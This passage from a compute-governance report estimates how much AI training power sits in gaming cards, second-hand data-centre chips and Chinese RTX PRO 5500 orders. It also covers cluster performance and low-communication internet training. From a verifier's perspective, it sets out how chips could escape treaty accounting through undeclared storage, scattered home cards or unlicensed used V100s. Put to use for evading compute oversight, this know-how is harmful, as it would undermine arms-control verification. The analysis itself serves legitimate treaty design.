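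The middle estimate of 7.5 million for consumer cards is a little over a third of that stock, but the share is falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chip stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. It roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to grow by a factor of two to three in 2026, which would bring cumulative sales to between 40 and 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The consumer cards would then equal between an eighth and a fifth of the AI chip stock.

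Between 2022 and 2024, Nvidia's AI chips overtook gaming cards in the computing power sold each quarter. In the third quarter of 2022, Nvidia sold about 215,000 A100s and 6,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate, together worth 74,000 H100-equivalents. Ten million RTX 30 cards, a normal quarter's shipments, would have held more than four times as much. Two years later, Nvidia sold about 790,000 H100s and H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) in a quarter. Manufacturers shipped 8.1 million graphics cards that quarter, which would have held only about 520,000 H100-equivalents even if every one had matched the RTX 40 average. A verification scheme that ignored gaming cards would have missed most of the new computing power in 2022, but would miss a much smaller share today.

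The gap will probably widen. Peddie expects card shipments to fall to 33.6 million in 2028, a quarter below the 2025 level. He blames the recent drop partly on demand from AI data centres, which has raised the price of memory. New cards are faster than the ones they replace, so the cards' total computing power can still grow, but slowly. The cards shipped in 2025 added at most about 3 million H100-equivalents, while AI chip sales added about 13 million.

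### What exists and what anyone could gather

A falling share doesn't help the verifier much, because a training run needs a fixed amount of computing power, however small a share of the world's that is. At 30% utilisation, the run of 10^25 operations needs 3,900 H100-equivalents, which is about 0.05% of the middle total, or one average card in every 1,900. The run of 10^26 operations needs one in 190. The cards hold enough computing power for either run, so only the difficulty of gathering them could rule one out.

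The difficulty depends heavily on the card. This table uses the middle case and 32-bit sums:

| Card | Cards in use | Needed for 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | Share of all cards of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1.0 million | 18,400 | 1.8% |
| RTX 4090 | 1.8 million | 23,300 | 1.3% |
| RTX 5070 | 9.1 million | 62,500 | 0.7% |
| RTX 3060 | 9.6 million | 151,000 | 1.6% |

The run of 10^26 operations needs ten times as many, including nearly a fifth of the world's RTX 5090s. Real pools would need even more if they ran below 30% utilisation.

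New cards would be easier to gather than old ones, which are mostly in homes, one to a household. If a million RTX 5090s have reached users since early 2025, the supply is about 55,000 a month. At that rate, the smaller run would need ten days of the world's supply, which a buyer could spread over a year and several distributors. The larger run would need more than three months of supply, and that purchase would be hard to hide from Nvidia or anyone watching prices. Both figures rely on Steam data, which misses RTX 5090s in AI servers, so the true supply is probably larger and a large purchase somewhat easier to hide.

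Some large groups of cards already exist. Rental companies such as Vast.ai offer gaming cards by the hour, and mining farms and internet cafés keep many in one place. The reported RTX PRO 5500 order is far larger than any of these groups needs to be. Even at the lower speed, it would give three companies enough computing power for about 160 simultaneous runs of 10^25 operations each. Nvidia knows which companies they are, so a treaty could bring these cards into a register simply by naming the model. Cards in private homes hold more computing power in total, but a pool could use only those whose owners agreed to join or sell.

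## Estimating the computing power of older data-centre chips

Data centres replace their accelerators every few years, and many of the old ones still work. These old chips hold far less computing power in total than the world's gaming cards, but they suit training better. Nvidia gave the V100 (2018) and the A100 (2020) fast stacked memory and direct links between chips, which its recent gaming cards lack. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes V100 servers whose links carry 300 gigabytes per second among each group of four chips. Old accelerators also change hands in large batches, and their first owners never had to register them.

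An A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a V100 does 125 trillion. At 30% utilisation, the 100-day run of 10^25 operations would need about 12,400 A100s or 31,000 V100s.

### The vintage rule

The growth of the chip stock limits how much of it can be old. Suppose the computing power of all AI chips ever sold grows by a factor of g each year. Then k years ago the total was smaller by a factor of g^k. Every chip that is now more than k years old belonged to that smaller total, so

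share of computing power more than k years old = 1 ÷ g^k

Epoch AI used this reasoning in early 2025 to argue that second-hand chips hardly affect its totals. It estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia chips was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year and assumed that chips spend three years in a data centre before resale. Second-hand chips would then account for less than a twelfth of the total.

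If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI's newer estimate has it, chips more than three years old make up 1/36 of the total, or just under 3%. That is about 560,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, more than any single data centre held at the time. According to Epoch AI, the largest in late December 2025 was an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, with 470,000 H100-equivalents. The older chips would also be enough for about 140 simultaneous training runs of 10^25 operations each.

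If growth had been steady, the rule would give a ceiling on working chips, because older chips are more likely to have failed. Growth hasn't been steady, and the answer also depends heavily on g, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1. The table compares the rule's results with totals that add Epoch AI's sales estimates from 2022 onwards to its older estimate of Nvidia's stock before then.

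| Age at the end of 2025 | Rule with g = 3.3 | Rule with g from 4.1 to 2.7 | Total from Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 3 years | 560,000 | 290,000 to 1.0 million | 620,000 |
| Over 4 years | 170,000 | 71,000 to 380,000 | 340,000 |
| Over 5 years | 51,000 | 17,000 to 140,000 | 140,000 |

The rule works well at three years, but at five it gives little more than a third of the estimated total, because Epoch AI measured the factor of 3.3 from 2022 onwards and the stock grew more slowly before that. An analyst should use the rule only for years in which someone measured the growth, and otherwise multiply the separate factors for each year.

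The rule also allows a forecast, because the computing power of chips more than three years old equals the total stock of three years ago, minus losses. At the end of 2026, this will be everything sold by the end of 2023, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. H100s and H800s (a version of the H100 for China) make up more than half of it. At the end of 2028, it will be everything sold by the end of 2025, or 20 million H100-equivalents. Old accelerators will then be mostly H100s and newer chips, and a treaty that exempts chips by age would exempt more computing power every year.

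Growth has slowed, which raises the old chips' share. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, updated in November 2026, estimates that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year. If the stock grows at that rate through 2026, the 1.9 million will make up nearly 4% of it.

### Age and generation

The rule can't be used to estimate how much computing power A100s and V100s hold, because Nvidia kept selling A100s long after their launch. Epoch AI's early-2025 estimate put Nvidia's data-centre chips at about 4 million H100-equivalents, of which 77% came from the Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives), 21% from the A100's generation and 2% from the V100's. The two older generations therefore held nearly a quarter of the computing power, although chips more than three years old held only about 8%.

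That estimate probably has too many A100s. Epoch AI knew of clusters that accounted for only about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and assumed that the other four-fifths had the same mix of chips. It also assumed that prices fall 30% a year from launch, and a lower price means more chips for the same revenue. The estimate implies that the stock of A100s grew by about 2.1 million in 2022 and 2023. Epoch AI's later data show sales of only 1.0 million in those two years, including the A800, a version for China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the later figure relies on Nvidia's comments to investors about which chips it was selling, and on reported A100 prices of $10,000 to $15,000, which are better evidence than the mix of chips in the known clusters.

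Combining the later figure with the older estimate for the years before 2022 gives about 1.7 million A100s and 880,000 V100s ever sold. Together, they had the computing power of about 650,000 H100s when new. The pre-2022 estimate may be too high, since it comes from the method that seems to have overcounted A100s.

### What the trackers miss

Lists of known clusters include a much smaller share of old chips than of new ones. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts chips in clusters that owners or analysts have described publicly. In July 2026 it listed 41,208 A100s and 460,904 working Hopper chips. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company shipped 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025, so the index covers roughly a ninth of that number. It covers about 4% of the A100s sold in 2022 and 2023, and a smaller share of all A100s. The index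 lists about eleven Hopper chips for every A100, and a verifier who assumed that ratio held worldwide would undercount A100s severalfold.

Epoch AI's Nvidia sales data begin in 2022, so they leave out nearly all V100s and the first year and a half of A100 sales. They also leave out the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip from 2023. Epoch AI warns that its records of who owns the chips are weaker for the years before 2023, when most A100s were sold.

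None of these sales figures subtract retired chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page explains that retirements have little effect on a total that grows this fast, and that many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Ignoring retirements is reasonable when estimating the world's total computing power, but a verifier looking for old chips has to count them, because the number left to find depends on how many have been retired.

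### How many still work

There is little evidence on how long accelerators last, and most of it measures failures that may not be permanent. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on George Ostrouchov and colleagues' study of Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia chips. *GATE* gives an average of about 2.8 years before a chip failed, or roughly 0.3 failures per chip per year. Titan's record probably understates how long newer chips last, since some of its original chips failed unusually early and their replacements lasted longer.

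Meta's experience was much better. It recorded 268 chip-related failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, or one failure for every nine years of a chip's operation. But this was a short run on new hardware, so it is weak evidence about wear in a chip's sixth year.

Frequent errors make a cluster harder to run, but they don't put many chips permanently out of use, because restarting the machine is often enough to fix them. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a university supercomputer with A100s, H100s and a cheaper Nvidia chip, the A40. Operators could clear many of the serious errors by resetting the chip or rebooting its server, and the average server was available 99.5% of the time.

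The table applies the two failure rates to the number of chips sold, as if every failure were permanent. The assumed average ages at the end of 2026 are 7 years for V100s, 5.5 years for the earlier A100s and 4.2 years for the later ones.

| Chips | Number sold | H100-equivalents if all still work | At Meta's failure rate | At Titan's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 880,000 | 110,000 | 50,000 | 13,000 |
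| A100, sold by the end of 2021 | 700,000 | 220,000 | 120,000 | 43,000 |
| A100 and A800, sold in 2022 and 2023 | 1.0 million | 320,000 | 200,000 | 91,000 |
| **Total** | **2.6 million** | **650,000** | **370,000** | **147,000** |

The true figure is probably higher than the Titan column shows, because so many failures are repairable. Even the computing power in that column would be enough for nearly 40 training runs of 10^25 operations. The larger run, of 10^26 operations, would need about a quarter of the computing power in the Titan column, or a tenth of that in the Meta column.

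The second-hand market also suggests that old chips last longer than is usually assumed. In its early-2025 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that chip lifetimes follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of a year and a half. Only about 2% of chips would then survive for eight years, so a V100 from early 2018 would almost certainly be dead by now. Yet Cao and colleagues ran 128 used V100s for a year, and they report that buyers can still get the chips in bulk.

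### After the first owner

Cao and colleagues put the usual time from delivery to retirement at about three years, in line with the warranty. Company accounts suggest a longer life, since many large operators spread the cost of their chips over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry has accused technology companies of making these periods too long. Fortune (2025) reports his estimate that the companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. It also reports a reply from the research firm Alpine Macro that such fears are overstated.

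The dispute affects where a verifier should look. If Burry is right, first owners will replace chips before the end of the lifespan used in their accounts, and more chips will reach the resale market. If chips remain worth running for six years, most A100s are still with the companies that bought them, where an inspector could count them. The accounts don't show which is true, because a chip with no book value may be in use, in storage or scrapped.

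V100s have reached the resale market in large numbers. The chip cost $10,000 at launch. Cao and colleagues paid $215 each for some in May 2024 and $170 in July, and by March 2026 the bulk price was about $60. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory sold for about $1,900 in March 2026, down from $12,000. Old chips are cheap partly because they use more electricity than newer ones for the same work, so falling prices don't mean they have stopped working.

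Nobody seems to publish resale volumes. Cao and colleagues say millions of chips enter the second-hand market with each product cycle, but they infer this from Nvidia's shipments and the three-year replacement cycle. They use a figure of more than 3 million data-centre chips shipped in 2023, whereas Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's main AI chips that year add up to 1.3 million. Cheaper data-centre chips may explain some of the gap.

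Research papers give some evidence that older chips are still in use. Air Street Press projects that papers will cite the A100 about 15,300 times in 2026, almost the same as in 2025, compared with about 9,800 times for the H100 and H200 combined. Citations of the V100 are falling by 34%. These figures lag behind actual use because papers appear months after the experiments they describe, but A100s were evidently still common in laboratories in 2025.

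The low prices weaken one argument for the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, that few individuals could afford so much computing power. The 128 V100s that Cao and colleagues ran have slightly more computing power by the American export formula, and a buyer could have built the whole cluster from used parts for about $22,000 in March 2026. The treaty would still require its owner to declare it, but cost would no longer keep such clusters rare. (Cao and colleagues used theirs to run finished models, which demands less of the links between chips than training does.)

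At the same prices, enough V100s for the 10^25 run would cost about $5 million with servers, and enough A100s would cost about $24 million without servers. An order that size would probably push prices up, since the A100 price comes from eBay listings, but the total would still be a minor expense for a state. A second-hand V100 is below the American performance thresholds for sale to China, so there would usually be no licence application to record its export.

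### Scrapped chips and hidden chips

The subtraction behind chip accounting needs an extra term once chips start to leave service:

unexplained chips = chips acquired − chips found in use − chips proven destroyed or sold

Suppose a country's companies bought 100,000 A100s five years ago and now declare 60,000. The other 40,000 may have broken, gone to a recycler, left the country or been stored in an undeclared warehouse. If nobody recorded what happened, a verifier can't tell from the ledger which of these is true. The 40,000 chips are enough for three training runs of 10^25 operations each. To rule out one such run, the verifier would have to find or document at least 27,600 of them.

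The verifier could instead estimate the losses from failure rates, but the results vary widely. At Meta's rate, about 57,000 of the original 100,000 chips would still work after five years, and at Titan's rate about 22,000. The difference of 35,000 chips is nearly enough for three training runs. A country could declare 60,000 chips, more than either rate predicts, and keep another 40,000 in storage without contradicting the failure statistics.

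A useful disposal record would have to identify each chip, for instance by serial number, and show that the processor itself was destroyed. Ordinary disposal paperwork serves to prove to a company that a recycler erased its data, and to comply with waste rules about what happens to the materials. A receipt for two tonnes of servers is enough for both purposes, but it doesn't show how many A100s were inside or whether the recycler removed and sold them. The recycler has a good reason to sell them, because each one fetches $1,900.

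The draft treaty's requirement for certified destruction would account for future disposals but not past ones. A company that crushed its V100s in 2023 can't have their destruction certified now, and its records may look the same as those of a company that kept them. Any treaty's opening inventory will therefore include some chips that nobody can prove still exist or have been destroyed.

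## Judging what the cards can train when gathered in one building

An RTX 4090 does the arithmetic for training at about a sixth of the speed of an H100. That comparison ignores how well the cards work together, and Nvidia designed gaming cards to work alone in a PC. A verifier assessing a hall full of them needs to know how much of their speed they keep in a cluster. In published tests they kept most of it, at least for models of moderate size. In 2026 Chinese companies began testing a new workstation card for training in clusters.

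### Small memory

An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, an RTX 5090 has 32, and a standard H100 has 80. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 200 billion parameters needs the memory of 134 RTX 4090s, 100 RTX 5090s or 40 H100s.

The text being processed needs memory too. A chip uses the intermediate results behind its guess to calculate corrections, so it has to keep those results until the guess is complete. Developers can discard most of them and recalculate them later. *MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cuts the memory needed for intermediate results by 90% but increases the arithmetic by a third.

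Sun and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, came close to the memory limit when they trained a Llama model with 34 billion parameters on 64 RTX 4090s. They spread 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter over all 64 cards, which took up 6.4 gigabytes on each. Each copy of the model ran on 16 cards and had to hold the other four bytes per parameter itself, which took up another 8.5 gigabytes per card. About five gigabytes remained for intermediate results, and three of the four older training methods they tried ran out of memory.

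Some researchers use the computer's ordinary memory to hold data that doesn't fit on the cards. The test server in *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) has 800 gigabytes of it available, about four times the combined memory of its eight RTX 4090s. A card reads ordinary memory far more slowly than its own, so a model that fits this way may still train too slowly to be useful.

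The RTX PRO 5500 largely removes the problem because it has 84 gigabytes of memory. The 200-billion-parameter model would fill 39 of these cards, compared with 40 H100s.

### Slow links

RTX 4090s in the same server exchange data through PCIe, the general-purpose slots on a computer's main board. Sun and colleagues list the combined speed in both directions as 64 gigabytes per second for each card, compared with 600 for an A100. How much this difference matters depends on how the developer divides the model.

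A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. A developer can split every layer among several cards, or give each card a few whole layers and send the output of its last layer to the next card. In a Llama model with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, each layer outputs about 42 megabytes of numbers for a text of 4,096 tokens.

Slow links rule out splitting every layer across gaming cards, but they hardly affect training in which each card holds whole layers. If eight cards split every layer, they have to combine partial results twice per layer. Each card sends about 150 megabytes per layer, which takes 4.6 milliseconds at a one-way speed of 32 gigabytes per second. Its share of the layer's arithmetic takes only about two milliseconds, so it would spend most of its time waiting. If each card holds five whole layers instead, it does nearly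 90 milliseconds of arithmetic and then sends 42 megabytes in 1.3 milliseconds.

The second method wastes time in another way. The last card has nothing to do until the first text reaches it, and cards fall idle again as the final corrections come back. In the standard arrangement,

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (n + p − 1)

where p is the number of cards in the line and n is the number of texts that each copy of the model processes per step. With eight cards and eight texts, the cards are idle 47% of the time. With 16 texts the figure is 30%.

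Sun and colleagues reduced this waste by splitting each text into slices and sending them down the line of cards separately. Each card can then start work sooner and store less at once. Using four slices per text reduced peak memory for intermediate results by more than 70%. The method is only software, so a verifier should not assume that a weakness measured on gaming cards one year will remain the next.

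The tests covered models that use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models need more memory for the same amount of arithmetic and usually send more data between chips, so gaming cards are probably less suited to training them.

### Drivers, licences and cooling

IAPS lists practical obstacles to using gaming cards in large clusters, including their shape, driver software and lack of support from Nvidia. It expects that a substantial engineering effort could overcome them.

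Nvidia's licence ban on using gaming cards in data centres is only a contract term. A company that breaks it may lose its warranty and customer support, but its cards will keep working. A government willing to break a treaty would hardly be deterred by Nvidia's terms. The ban also covers only consumer cards, so it should not affect a company that buys RTX PRO 5500s.

Limits built into the cards have more effect. IAPS notes that Nvidia has deliberately held back the AI performance of some consumer cards, and the half-speed 32-bit sums are probably an example.

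Cooling gaming cards mostly takes extra space and money. A gaming card has large fans that blow much of its heat back into the PC case, whereas a typical AI server pushes air in one direction through thin cards packed side by side. Gaming cards are thick, so they need more room, and they slow down if they get too hot. Eight-card RTX 4090 servers were already an ordinary product by October 2024 and sold for about $30,000 each, so a buyer would not necessarily need a workshop to convert the cards.

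### What 64 cards achieved

Sun and colleagues compared their 64 RTX 4090s with 32 A100s by training the same three Llama models on both. The last column shows how many RTX 4090s would be needed to complete 10^25 operations in 100 days at the measured speed.

| Model size (parameters) | Speed per RTX 4090 (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak | Speed per A100 (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak | RTX 4090s for 10^25 FLOP |
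|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 111.7 | 68% | 220.4 | 71% | 10,400 |
| 13 billion | 116.0 | 70% | 221.4 | 71% | 10,000 |
| 34 billion | 101.5 | 62% | 213.9 | 69% | 11,400 |

Sun and colleagues report a best utilisation of 35% for the RTX 4090, measured against its peak of 330 trillion operations per second with 16-bit sums. But they trained with 32-bit sums, for which the peak is 165 trillion, so the table uses that lower peak. Applying their 35% to it would underestimate the cards' training speed by half.

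On the 13-billion-parameter model, each RTX 4090 did 52% as much work as an A100. The 4090's peak speed at this precision is 53% of the A100's, so nearly the whole gap came from slower arithmetic, and the card's small memory and slow links hardly slowed it. On the largest model the ratio fell to 47%, which means memory and links slowed the card by about a tenth.

Each test lasted only 100 training steps, or about ten minutes for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the tests measured speed and did not produce a finished model. They also used the standard 16-bit number format, and Sun and colleagues warn that values in this format can overflow (become too large to store) during training.

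The models were small for a run of 10^25 operations. A 34-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on 49 trillion tokens to use that much computing, six times as many as the 200-billion-parameter model in the running example. A developer would probably want a larger model, which would need a longer line of cards.

Cards in a bigger cluster also spend more time idle. The cluster runs more copies of the model, so if the total text per step stays the same, each copy gets less of it. Sun and colleagues simulated this by giving their 64 cards less text per step. In the setting that represented 2,048 cards, their figures imply about 89 trillion operations per second for each card, 23% less than in the main test. At that speed, the 10^25 run would need 13,000 cards. The simulation leaves out the extra network traffic in a real 2,048-card cluster.

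Hardware failures would also slow training. Sun and colleagues cite about one failure every 12 hours for a thousand A100s, and estimate that a thousand RTX 4090s would lose less than 5% of their time to failures. At the A100 rate, a cluster of 10,000 cards would fail every 72 minutes, and if each recovery took five minutes, the run would lose about 7% of its time. The larger run, on 100,000 cards, would fail every seven minutes and could hardly make progress without a better way to recover. At Meta's failure rate on H100s, which was six to seven times lower, the larger cluster would fail about every 47 minutes. Neither rate comes from gaming cards, so reliability is one of the least certain parts of the estimate for 10^26.

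### The running example in cards

Earlier estimates assumed that a pool reaches 30% of its peak speed. The measured speeds are about twice that, and the number of cards falls by half:

| Chip | Number for 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 30% of peak | Number at the speed measured on the 34-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 23,300 | 11,400 |
| RTX 5090 | 18,400 | 9,000, if it reaches the same share of peak as the RTX 4090 |
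| A100 | 12,400 | 5,400 |

The run of 10^26 operations needs ten times as many of each.

The requirement probably lies between the two columns. The A100s in this test far exceeded the 30% to 50% that large purpose-built clusters commonly reach, so any chip would probably lose some speed between a 64-card test and a 10,000-card run. A verifier who doesn't want to miss a pool should still plan around the lower number. By that number, the owner of 9,200 RTX 5090s in the earlier example would have just enough for the 10^25 run, even at the precision that training usually needs.

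Cost would not be a major obstacle for a state. At $30,000 for an eight-card server, 11,400 RTX 4090s would cost about $43 million, not including networking and the building. That many cards would be about 0.6% of the RTX 4090s still in use.

### What IAPS forecast

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the IAPS study, asks how many gaming cards China could stockpile by 2035 and what it could train with them. IAPS wrote it in about 2024, when GPT-5 was still to come. It interviewed experts in distributed computing, reviewed the literature and simulated three scenarios:

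- In the baseline scenario, Chinese buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke tighter American rules. IAPS considered this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely worked and policy on gaming cards did not change much.
- In the massive investment scenario, they spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS called this implausible, because imports on that scale would probably make the American government react, and treated it as an upper bound.
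- In the improved enforcement scenario, they have less access to legal imports and have to smuggle some of the cards.

A well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years, by IAPS's estimate, and better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offered three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar.

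IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. The stockpile could still replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, train a model with as much computing as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use, but it could not keep up with the frontier. IAPS expected it to hold at most about a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips China would make for itself.

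Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. At the speed Sun and colleagues measured on the 13-billion-parameter model, 200,000 RTX 4090s would finish that in ten days. At a quarter of that speed, they would finish within six weeks.

The threefold gap also looks about right for the chips of the time. An H100 running at 30% to 50% of its peak does 2.6 to 4.3 times as much work as an RTX 4090 did in the same tests. The gap has widened faster with newer chips than IAPS expected. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip from the generation after the H100, has a peak of about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 30% to 50% of that peak, it does five to eight times as much work as an RTX 5090 running at 70% of its peak. The gap IAPS forecast for 2035 therefore appeared about ten years early, though Chinese companies cannot legally buy the B200.

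### Orders and deliveries in 2026

News reports in late 2026 gave very different numbers for China's card purchases, partly because they counted different things. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*, from October, relays a Financial Times report that Chinese technology companies had bought over a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards. Most of the figures that followed counted something other than purchases.

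Later that month, Reuters reported the three-million-card order from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, at about $11,400 per RTX PRO 5500. BNN Bloomberg's version of the story, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), put orders from all customers in China at more than six million cards. *中, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that the total had passed ten million by early December.

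Nvidia cannot make that many. Reuters' sources said it would produce at most three million cards worldwide in 2027, and buyers might receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, says customers should expect early samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, citing Bloomberg, puts deliveries over the next few months at tens of thousands of cards. According to 정, Nvidia plans to make six million over one to two years, which roughly fits the three-million limit for 2027.

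The figures would have very different implications for a verifier. The table assumes that a run of 10^25 operations takes 9,000 cards, as it would with the RTX 5090.

| What the figure counts | RTX PRO 5500s | Runs of 10^25 FLOP at the same time, in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries over the next few months, at 1% of orders | About 60,000 | 7 |
| 5% to 10% of the six million ordered by October | 300,000 to 600,000 | 33 to 67 |
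| Nvidia's maximum output in 2027 | 3 million | 330 |
| Orders by December | Over 10 million | Over 1,100 |

Orders are a poor guide to how much hardware customers have. When a supplier rations a product, customers have a reason to ask for more than they need, and an order adds no computing power until Nvidia fills it. The reports also rest on anonymous sources. HardverFokusz's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026) notes that Nvidia had acknowledged growing demand but the companies had not confirmed specific orders.

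According to a headline on the same page, Nvidia had denied stopping production of the RTX 5090. The RTX PRO 5500 uses the same processor, so each one Nvidia makes uses a chip that could have gone into a gaming card. RTX 5090s may become scarcer as a result, but a verifier should not treat their number as fixed.

Smaller buyers matter too. Weimob, a Chinese company that sells commerce and marketing services, plans a cluster of about 5,000 RTX PRO 5500s and intends to rent out spare capacity, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). The cluster could do 10^25 operations in about 180 days. A record of the sale would name Weimob but not its renters, who would appear only in Weimob's own records.

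### Running models and training them

Sources in Stan's account say the large buyers plan to use the cards mainly for inference, which means running finished models to answer requests. Inference is much easier than training for cards of this kind, because a model may fit on a single card or server, different servers can answer different requests, and the servers don't have to pool corrections to the model across the building.

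The plans may be changing. Citing three people with direct knowledge, Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training* (The Information) that ByteDance and other Chinese companies recently found they could train models by connecting large numbers of desktop chips. 정 adds that these were early tests and that the cards could pretrain small models. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Linking so many cards also raised power use and running costs.

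This fits what Sun and colleagues found on a weaker card with less than a third of the memory, but it doesn't show that anyone has done a large run. Nvidia had told customers not to expect even samples until December, so the tests probably used far fewer than the 9,000 cards that the 10^25 run needs.

An owner can also move cards from inference to training later. The main physical difference between training and inference clusters is that a large training run needs a fast network between servers, while inference often doesn't. For a verifier, a fast network joining thousands of cards is therefore better evidence that a cluster can train large models than the buyer's stated purpose is.

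### The forecast against events

Chinese companies bought more than a million cards, in a single year according to the Tom's Hardware headline. IAPS had expected hundreds of thousands to millions over a decade, so the buying has been much faster than the low end of that range. But IAPS imagined a single buyer stockpiling cards to build one supercomputer, whereas several rival companies bought these cards, mostly for their own services.

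The purchases are still modest compared with China's other sources of computing power. If all million cards were as fast as the RTX 5090, they would equal about 210,000 H100s when adding up results in 32-bit precision, but many were probably slower. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of AI chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's total.

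IAPS expected a shortage of Chinese chips to be the main driver of such buying, and it was right on this point. Tom's Hardware reports that China doubled its production of AI chips in 2026 and still could not meet demand. 정 quotes Huawei's rotating chairman as saying the company was limiting foreign sales because it struggled to supply customers at home.

IAPS expected the American government to react to very large imports. According to 정, the new American rule of November 2026 targeted a different source of computing power, requiring licences for AI chips bound for foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Those companies had been developing models on rented Nvidia chips abroad, so the rule gave them another reason to want cards in China.

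All three scenarios depend on what Chinese buyers and the American government do, but the Chinese government has also intervened. In September 2025 its internet regulator told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, an earlier workstation card for the Chinese market, and to cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). Several companies had been planning to order tens of thousands of the cards.

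Demand for that card was already weak. The Standard's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms* reports that it cost around 50,000 yuan and was slower than the RTX 5090, which buyers could get on the grey market for less than half the price. It also says that companies were then hoping for permission to buy better chips. A year later that hope had faded, and the same companies ordered millions of a similar product. Forecasts of card purchases therefore depend heavily on what other chips buyers expect to get.

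The price advantage has also shrunk. At $11,400 each, 9,000 RTX PRO 5500s would cost about $103 million without servers. That is more than twice the cost of the RTX 4090s for the same run, even with servers included. Companies pay this partly for the larger memory and partly because they have few legal alternatives.

IAPS's conclusion about parity still looks sound, though the reason needs updating. If Nvidia made six million RTX PRO 5500s and sold them all to China, the cards would provide between 1.3 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, depending on whether they slow down for 32-bit sums. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Yet six million cards would be enough for more than 60 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models each took fewer operations than one such run. China's buyers would fall behind in computing power for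 experiments and serving users long before they ran short of cards for a single large training run.

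## Judging what can be trained when the hardware is spread across the internet

A verifier can look for a hall with 9,000 gaming cards. An owner can avoid needing a hall by scattering the cards among houses and small offices, but then has to connect them over ordinary internet lines, which carry thousands of times less data than the links in a data centre.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a large model over the internet without changing the usual training method. It uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained in about 235,000 steps. At each step, every copy of the model has to send its corrections and receive the combined ones, at 32 bits per parameter each way. That is 43 trillion bits, which would take eight days at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload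 speed. The whole run would take about 5,000 years. For each exchange to finish in ten minutes, the model could have at most 600 million parameters.

### Sending less data, less often

The best-known remedy is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then calculates how far its copy has moved from the shared starting model. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared model, and start again from the result. Exchanging data only every 500 steps would cut the data transfer time for DeepSeek-V3 from 5,000 years to ten. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers saw only a small loss of quality at that interval.

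Sites can also make each exchange smaller. Rounding every correction from 32 bits to 4 would cut the ten years to 15 months. A site can also send only its largest corrections. It keeps a running total of what it left out and adds that to the next exchange, so small corrections are eventually sent. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model one part at a time while the chips keep computing, which avoids much of the remaining delay.

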